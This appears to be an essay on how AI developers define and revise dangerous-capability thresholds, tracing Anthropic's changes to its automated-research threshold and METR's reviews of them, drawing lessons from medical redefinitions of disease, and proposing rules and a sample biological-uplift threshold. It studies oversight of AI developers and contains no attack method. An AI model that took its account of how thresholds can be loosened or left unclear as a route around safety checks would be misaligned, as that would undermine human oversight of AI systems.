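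Under the revision, steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if it would have been far slower without AI. In the top row, progress is more than twice as fast as it would be without AI, but still a little slower than it used to be. The change is relevant to the danger because the policy's stated reason for the threshold is that faster AI progress could make other threats develop very quickly, and progress at an ordinary pace wouldn't do that.

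However, the April wording would have given an earlier warning. A developer whose pace would fall by more than half without AI already depends on AI for its research, and a somewhat better model could turn steady progress into rapid progress. The second row is also harder to dismiss than the top one, because AI has made progress there 50 per cent faster than ever before.

The July wording adds requirements and removes none, so it can only change a case from crossed to not crossed. It changed the result for a real model only if Anthropic's progress in July was at least twice what it would have been without AI, but less than twice its earlier best.

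In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, but it made poor choices about what to measure in a more open-ended research task. METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. A model can be on trend because AI isn't helping much with research or because AI is making up for a slowdown, and METR's tests couldn't distinguish between the two.

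### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its determination after the July revision in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the report, adds that the models' capabilities were growing faster than linearly, but short of "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

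*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version, which METR read and which was less definite. The public report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which partly justifies the public wording. But if the true factor was slightly above two, and progress was less than twice its earlier best, the July revision did change the result.

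METR published its review of the August finding on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", but did not conclude that they had. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

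METR was right about this. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of only 0.2, the chance that the true figure was at least 2 would be about 44 per cent. A developer that had to act unless the chance of a crossing was below 5 per cent would have treated the threshold as crossed. Anthropic instead reported whether its best guess was above or below the threshold.

### METR's October figures and Cotra's reading

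*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a second METR report, published the same day, on how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. A small team spent 11 weeks examining data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

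The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and read only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's central figures support this on one reading of the definition but not on another. If the earlier pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2, and the actual pace is only about 1.7 times that. Anthropic would have doubled its earlier pace but not the pace it could expect now without AI. The July wording requires doubling both, while Cotra's summary of it mentions only the earlier pace.

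But "the rate we'd expect" could also mean the ordinary rate, before any recent increase in staff or computing power. A separate clause in the policy covers such increases, and it requires only that it be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation. Eighty per cent easily meets that standard, so on this reading Cotra is right, provided METR's comparison period was as fast as Anthropic's best earlier stretch. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. After four rewordings of the threshold, careful readers could still disagree about whether the same numbers show that Anthropic had crossed it.

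### Met in the prospectus, not met by the model

Anthropic's position changed within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a prospectus describing the main risks to investors. Cotra quotes the version from the first week of November, in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on 10 November, the company declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Yet its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says that this model had not met the threshold.

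Both statements can be true. Under the policy, Anthropic can find dramatic acceleration if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubled rate of progress, so a forecast is enough. The rate of progress also describes a company over a period of time, not a single model. A system card can report whether a model could replace the research staff, but it is an odd place to report whether the company's rate of progress has doubled. Someone who read only the card would conclude that Anthropic was still below the threshold, while an investor would conclude that Anthropic had reached it.

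The declaration counts in Anthropic's favour, because it came before a model had met the threshold, when the company could have kept saying "not yet". But it is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because a company that leaves a serious risk out of a prospectus can face lawsuits, and investors may take rapid progress as good news. Declaring also required fairly little of Anthropic. At this threshold it plans to log and analyse all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically, strengthen its testing of safeguards and publish Risk Reports with outside review. Its plans also include ambitious security research projects, which it had already launched by April. It lists security good enough to stop the most capable attackers among its recommendations for the industry.

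A declaration based on a forecast could also prove premature if the expected models are less capable than predicted. Recent forecasts, however, have underestimated progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Why the acceleration shows up late

Forecasts matter here because a developer has to train or release several models before it can tell a lasting change in the rate of progress from one unusually good model.

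Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, shows how the same scores can put the speedup below or above the threshold, depending on when one assumes the pace of progress changed. Anthropic scores its models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, a gain that had previously taken about six months. If the pace changed with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times, which is just below the threshold. If it changed with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times, which is well above it.

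More models would show whether progress has sped up, but only after a delay. Suppose progress doubles from 15.5 points a year to 31, and individual models typically land 3 points above or below the trend. The gap between the old and new trends grows by about 1.3 points a month, so it takes nearly five months to reach 6 points, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in more than nine months at the old pace.

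Anthropic's published estimates rose in much this way over roughly six weeks. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in a later card, and then to about 1.9 times once METR's report added recent internal models. Research may have sped up a little in that time, but much of the increase probably came from newer data showing a pace Anthropic had already reached. Mowshowitz also points out that people who saw only the public models could reasonably have taken Mythos for a one-time jump rather than a lasting change in the trend.

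In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. It found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and coarse to show much, had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, too late to guide the release decision. That evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field.

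METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which would show a change before it affected finished models. Tests of research ability could serve this purpose, but they are becoming too easy. METR would have needed harder tasks than the 38 it used to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds with lighter requirements.

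### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can argue about the capability index because METR published results based on it. But the definition also depends on whether AI caused the acceleration and whether more is likely to follow, and the index can't establish either. According to Cotra, the public report omits METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is relevant to whether progress will keep speeding up. Outsiders therefore have a disputed measure of the pace of progress, and they have to take the judgments about its cause and likely continuation largely on trust.

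Full access to the evidence might not settle the question, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing.

The August report left out Anthropic's private estimate that it might have exceeded a factor of two. Publishing that estimate would not have given competitors a training method to copy, and omitting it made readers more confident than the company itself that the threshold had not yet been reached.

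### Honest repair or drift

One can read this history as a good-faith effort to fix a definition that was hard to write. Nobody had measured the automation of AI research before, and the early wording was ambiguous. The April revision answered a real question from readers, and the July revision tied the threshold more closely to the danger that motivated it. Four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met, which a company trying to avoid it would be unlikely to do.

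The case for drift rests mostly on when Anthropic changed its thresholds and in which direction. It dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after announcing that it was struggling to rule out a crossing. The July revision could only make a crossing harder to declare, and it took effect a week before the date for which METR later found a crossing plausible. By the time Anthropic declared the threshold met, its policy required less than it once had of a company that crossed it.

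The July change looks more like a repair than the February change does. The July change has a good reason behind it and delayed a declaration by a few months at most, if at all. The February change removed the level that a model was closest to reaching, although Anthropic kept the main safeguard attached to it. Nobody has shown that a model had reached the old threshold before either change, so neither is a proven case of retrospective reclassification. Anthropic could largely settle the question for July by publishing estimates of how much faster its progress was on 15 July than it would have been without AI, and how much faster than its earlier best. Publishing these estimates would not show competitors how to train a better model.

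## Rules for setting a threshold and for changing it

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic was correcting its threshold or letting it drift, partly because AI developers have no agreed procedure for changing one. Pistillo lists the lack of clear mechanisms for regular updates among the criticisms of developers' safety policies. Medical panels also lacked an agreed procedure until 2017, when a working group published a checklist for redefining a disease.

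### Medicine's checklist

The group belonged to the Guidelines International Network, an association of organisations that write medical guidelines. *How to rein in the widening disease definitions* (Moynihan and Horvath, 2017) reports that the network set up the group after an earlier study by Moynihan found panels widening definitions without rigorously examining the harms. According to *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases* (Doust, Vandvik and colleagues, 2017), the group's 13 members found 12 possible issues in the literature, commented on them in writing, met for a day and ended up with eight questions.

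*A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset* (Sanders, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reprints the questions. The right-hand column below adapts each question to AI, which the working group did not do.

| Item | Question about a disease | Equivalent for an AI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | How do the old and new definitions differ? | What does each wording cover that the other doesn't? |
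| Number affected | How will the count of patients change? | Which past models change classification? |
| Trigger | Why consider a change now? | What fault did someone find, and when? |
| Prognostic ability | Does the new definition predict important outcomes better than the old one? | Does it better predict real harm, or a good stand-in for harm? |
| Precision and accuracy | Would the same doctor, or another one, reach the same diagnosis again? | Would two teams testing one model agree? |
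| Benefit | What do patients gain if the new definition changes their diagnosis? | What harm would safeguards on the affected models prevent? |
| Harm | What do those patients and society lose? | What would the safeguards cost users and the developer? |
| Net effect | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Do they? |

The checklist requires a panel to look for these answers, but no answer bars the panel from making the change. The checklist also applies only when a panel proposes a new definition. *Potential Consequences of Changing Disease Classifications* (2020) points out that what counts as a disease can also change when doctors adopt a new test or start diagnosing milder cases under the same definition. Rules for AI thresholds also have to cover new tests and new interpretations of existing wording.

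### What happened when people used it

The clearest example of a panel using the checklist concerns gestational diabetes, which is high blood sugar first detected during pregnancy. A large 2008 study found that the risks to mother and baby rise steadily with the mother's blood sugar. *Should we treat mild gestational diabetes?* notes that the study found no clear threshold. In 2010 an international panel still agreed on cutoffs, set at the blood sugar levels where the odds of certain complications were 1.75 times those at the average level.

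Moynihan and Horvath report that an independent panel at the US National Institutes of Health rejected these cutoffs in 2013 because it saw no convincing evidence that the newly diagnosed women would benefit. Australia adopted them in 2014 over the objections of its college of general practitioners. *‘Milestone’ update to diabetes guidelines* (Attwooll, 2025) reports that the recorded rate of gestational diabetes rose from 6.1 per cent in 2011–12 to 19.3 per cent in 2021–22, and that the rise sped up after the change.

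A trial in New Zealand then randomly assigned 4,061 women to the international cutoffs or to the country's own higher ones. Doctors diagnosed 15.3 per cent of the first group and 6.1 per cent of the second, but unusually large babies were equally common in both groups. Among women whose readings fell between the two sets of cutoffs, treatment halved the risk of a large baby but raised the risk of a small one.

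In 2025 the Australasian Diabetes in Pregnancy Society raised the cutoffs. The one for fasting glucose, for example, rose from 5.1 to 5.3 millimoles per litre. Sweeting, Hare and colleagues assessed the change against the checklist in *Australasian Diabetes in Pregnancy Society (ADIPS) 2025 consensus recommendations* (2025). They acknowledged that some women at risk would lose the diagnosis, and suggested that doctors might screen these women for diabetes after pregnancy.

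The panel would probably have raised the cutoffs without the checklist, because it had new trials and years of complaints from family doctors to consider.

The checklist's main use so far has been to expose gaps after a panel has made its decision.

Sanders and colleagues used it that way on the 2013 redefinition of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The old definition required some symptoms that caused impairment before age 7. The new one required several symptoms before age 12 and dropped the impairment requirement. The committee expected a "negligible" effect on the number of diagnoses, based on a study of 2,322 British twins in which the later age added 2 children to 66. But that study tested only the change of age. The committee had no estimate of the effect of dropping impairment, and no study had followed the people whom only the new definition covered.

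Two of the four reviewers had helped write the checklist, so they weren't neutral, but anyone can check the gaps they found. Their review also suggests that AI developers should test each part of a revision separately. Anthropic changed several parts of its novel-weapons threshold at once in May 2026, and judging those changes together can't show which ones matter.

### Eight rules for AI developers

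The table lists these lessons as rules. "Inference" marks a rule, or part of a rule, that follows from the medical and AI cases but that none of the named sources proposes for AI thresholds.

| Rule | Failure it mainly guards against | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the wording and test plan before anyone sees results | Both | Anthropic's 2023 policy and the EU's Code of Practice |
| Name who decides, and by when | Retrospective reclassification | Company policies name the people; the deadline is an inference |
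| Set a separate early-warning threshold | Premature declaration | Google's alert thresholds |
| Treat an unclear or overdue determination as a crossing | Retrospective reclassification | OpenAI and Anthropic have done this for unclear results; "overdue" is an inference |
| Apply a looser threshold only to later models | Retrospective reclassification | Inference |
| Back-test every revision and publish both classifications | Both | The checklist and the CDC's practice; using it for AI is an inference |
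| Have someone without a stake approve a looser threshold | Retrospective reclassification | Medicine's conflict rules; using them for AI thresholds is an inference |
| Lift safeguards only on evidence as strong as the evidence for imposing them | Retrospective reclassification | Inference, partly from the Red List's waiting period |

**Fixing the test plan** in advance can leave a developer with outdated tests, as happened to Anthropic. A developer can reduce this problem by fixing a plan for each model shortly before testing it, much as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they enrol patients. A harder problem is that a new model may be dangerous in a way the plan doesn't cover. The developer should therefore let unplanned evidence support a finding that the model has crossed the threshold, but not a finding that it hasn't, and accept that this will cause more false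 alarms.

A deadline can produce rushed work, which was Anthropic's complaint about testing every three months. It could also push a developer to conclude too quickly that a threshold has not been crossed. Counting unclear and overdue determinations as crossings removes that pressure, because a developer that needs more time can take it with the safeguards in place.

Requiring safeguards when a model has only a modest chance of being dangerous will impose many needless ones, but it can still do less harm than waiting. Suppose ten models each have a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as safeguarding a harmless one. If needless safeguards on one model count as a loss of 1, acting on all ten will burden an average of eight harmless models, a loss of 8, while waiting on all ten will miss an average of two dangerous ones, a loss of 38.

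The main objection is that a developer can leave a model in this state forever and never commit to a finding. The Medical Republic's *‘Milestone’ GDM guidelines raise thresholds* quotes Paul Glasziou, who co-wrote the checklist, advising doctors to treat a surprising borderline result as provisional and repeat the test before they label the patient. To meet this objection, a developer could likewise record a model as "treated as crossed", keep the safeguards on while it tests again, and commit to publishing a final finding by a second date.

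An early-warning threshold can cause the same confusion as a prediabetes label. It is most useful if crossing it triggers a specific task, such as building filters or starting a laboratory trial.

### Does a ban on revision lock in mistakes?

The rule about later models faces the most serious objection. Australia used its gestational diabetes cutoffs for 11 years before its specialists raised them, and developers wrote most AI thresholds with much less evidence. If a threshold turns out to be too low, the rule keeps safeguards on an old model while a more capable new one goes without them. This looks absurd, and staff who think so will look for ways around the rule.

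This rule lets a developer correct a threshold at any time, as long as it doesn't use the correction to clear a model it has already built, so the criticism would be fair only against a total ban on revision. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so most mistakes would affect a model for much less than 11 years. The rule should restrict only corrections that raise a threshold. If a developer discovers that its threshold was too high, it should immediately apply the lower one to every model.

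The safest rule is to apply a revised threshold only to models whose training begins after the developer publishes the revision, because a developer may have a good idea of a model's abilities before formal testing starts. Under that rule, Anthropic would have judged its models of 15 July 2026 by its April wording on automated research, not by wording that was a week old. If a threshold measures a company's pace of research, the new wording would apply to later periods instead of later models.

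The rule on lifting safeguards lets a developer remove them from an old model if new evidence shows that the model is harmless, without rewriting the record of why it imposed them. The new evidence must be as strong as the evidence for imposing them, and "as strong" has to refer to quality. A developer that imposed safeguards because of an inconclusive test shouldn't be able to lift them with another inconclusive test. It should have to show that the chance of danger is below the level at which it would act, and it shouldn't be able to overturn a laboratory trial with a written quiz. The drawback is that proving a model harmless can take longer than the model stays in use.

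Back-testing is easy for medical researchers who have good records. *Potential Impact of Revising the Diagnostic Criteria for Gestational Diabetes*, for instance, reuses data from the New Zealand trial. AI developers have so few models that a back-test may show no change just by chance, and a developer could pick the models that make its revision look harmless. The back-test should therefore include every model the developer has released in, say, the past two years.

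**Outside approval** is slow. *Revision process for the International statistical classification of diseases* (White, Kita and colleagues, 2026) describes how the World Health Organization updates its worldwide list of diseases. Anyone can propose a change. One committee, whose members declare their conflicts of interest every year, checks the science, and a second checks the effect on health statistics. Deleted terms stay searchable. Between 2021 and 2025 the first committee dealt with 256 proposals, accepted 69 per cent and took 13.8 months on average. Anthropic replaced its February 2026 wording on automated research in April and again in July, both times before a review of that length would have finished.

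A developer could give its reviewers 60 days to assess a proposed change and keep the old threshold until they approve the new one. Reviewers who are unaffected by needless safeguards may be too cautious, however, just as a developer that bears little of the harm from an epidemic may be too bold. To help with this, the developer could ask them only whether the old definition has a fault that someone could see without knowing any model's score.

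Reviewers should also require the developer to answer its critics in writing. *Changing definitions of disease*, a review of successive criteria for Alzheimer's disease, found little sign that the committees had responded to criticism, so critics repeated their arguments after later revisions.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far left the choice of dangerous levels largely to developers, and regulate how developers describe and change them.

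Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one their model has not reached. Anthropic had made a similar promise, to define the next level in advance, but dropped it in 2025. Developers must record how and why they changed each version of their framework and give the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The public may see only a summary. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

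California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, to follow it, and to review it every year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers agreed to bring it close to SB 53, with similar duties to publish a framework and justify changes.

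These three laws make it harder to change a threshold in secret, but none stops a developer from loosening one after seeing a model's results. In California, a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. None of the laws requires a back-test or an outsider's approval for a change. The duty to justify changes applies only to the text of the framework, so a developer that interprets the same text more leniently may not have to announce anything.

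The law can still limit the effect of a voluntary revision. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its separate framework for regulators covers "harmful manipulation", a risk the EU code requires developers to assess. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and has not yet described levels for it.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI change their own rules

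At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes the new policy on or before the day it takes effect and lists the changes in its changelog. Under OpenAI's framework for regulators, several senior officials can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update.

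Anthropic's procedure is better on timing, because outsiders see a change by the time it applies, and clearer about who has to approve the change. But Anthropic's explanations vary in quality. For the July 2026 change to the research threshold, it described the case that had prompted the change and explained why that case should not count. Its changelog entry for the May change to the novel-weapons threshold gives only the aim, "to better track the threat model of concern".

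Anthropic leaves "judgment calls on policy interpretation" to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and its policy doesn't require the company to publish them. An outside firm reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but it checks only whether the company followed its procedures. Anthropic promises to try not to weaken its safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them", but it makes no such promise about thresholds.

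OpenAI's 30-day promise covers its framework for regulators but not its Preparedness Framework. Both documents define Critical, so if OpenAI rewrites the definition and wants them to match, it will have to publish its reasons.

Neither company's procedure requires a back-test, restricts a looser threshold to later models, or lets an outsider with no stake block a change.

### A sample threshold

The invented threshold below follows the eight rules. It concerns amateurs who might use an AI model to make a known pathogen.

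| Part | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model raises the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work by at least 20 percentage points, compared with the internet and no AI |
| Early warning | A score of 50 to 69 on 100 unpublished laboratory questions. The developer starts building safeguards |
| Provisional crossing | A score of 70 or more. The developer switches safeguards on and starts a trial |
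| Trial | 200 novices with the model and 200 without. "Crossed" if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval is at or above 20 points, "not crossed" if all of it is below 20, otherwise "treated as crossed" |
| Decision | The board's safety committee decides within 30 days of the quick test and within nine months on the trial. If it is late, the model counts as crossed |
| Changes | Three outsiders with no financial interest approve any looser version, which applies only to models whose training starts afterwards. The developer publishes a back-test |
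| Lifting safeguards | A trial at least as large as the one that imposed them, or a full trial if a quick test did, and the outsiders' agreement |

Model A is an example of a premature alarm. It scores 78 on the questions, so the developer switches on the safeguards and records the model as "treated as crossed". In the trial, 24 of the 200 novices without the model succeed (12 per cent), as do 34 of the 200 with it (17 per cent). The uplift is 5 points, with an interval from about −2 to 12. The committee finds that the model has not crossed the threshold, the outsiders agree, and the developer removes the safeguards. Users faced several months of unnecessary filters, but the developer never claimed that the model was dangerous.

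Model B scores 84. In its trial, 12 per cent of participants succeed without the model and 42 per cent with it, an uplift of 30 points with an interval from about 22 to 38. The committee finds that the model has crossed the threshold. Some managers then argue that only an uplift of 40 points is "meaningful". They can't point to a fault in the threshold that anyone could have seen before the trial, so the outsiders refuse the change. Even an approved change would not have applied to model B.

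A year later, a biologist points out that novices can complete the stand-in task with a ready-made kit, and that no such kit exists for dangerous pathogens. This justifies revising the test, because anyone could have noticed the problem without seeing a score. The developer designs a task that can't be done with the kit and tests model B and a newer model, C, on it.

| Model | Uplift on old task | Uplift on new task | Old threshold | New threshold |
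|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 points | 9 points (interval 4 to 14) | Crossed | Not crossed |
| C | 34 points | 28 points (interval 21 to 35) | Crossed | Crossed |

The outsiders approve the new task for later models. Model B's original classification stays on the record beside the new one. The developer then applies to lift B's safeguards, citing the new trial, which was as large as the old one. The outsiders agree, so the developer has corrected its mistake, but only after B had carried the safeguards for more than a year.

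Testing for the sample threshold might cost about $5 million for a trial with 400 people, since the 2025 Active Site trial cost $1.9 million for 153. A large developer could afford that. Time is a bigger problem, because the Active Site trial took over a year and the sample allows nine months. The 20-point figure is also a guess, since nobody knows how much uplift makes an epidemic likely, and the checklist's question about predicting outcomes has no good answer yet.

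The Active Site results also allow a rough back-test of the sample rule. On the three core tasks together, people with AI did slightly worse than people without it, with an interval for the difference from about −9 to 6 points. The rule would classify the models as "not crossed". On growing cells, people with AI did 13.5 points better, with an interval from about −2 to 29, and the rule would classify the same models as "crossed". A developer who could choose the task after seeing these results could therefore have reached either classification.
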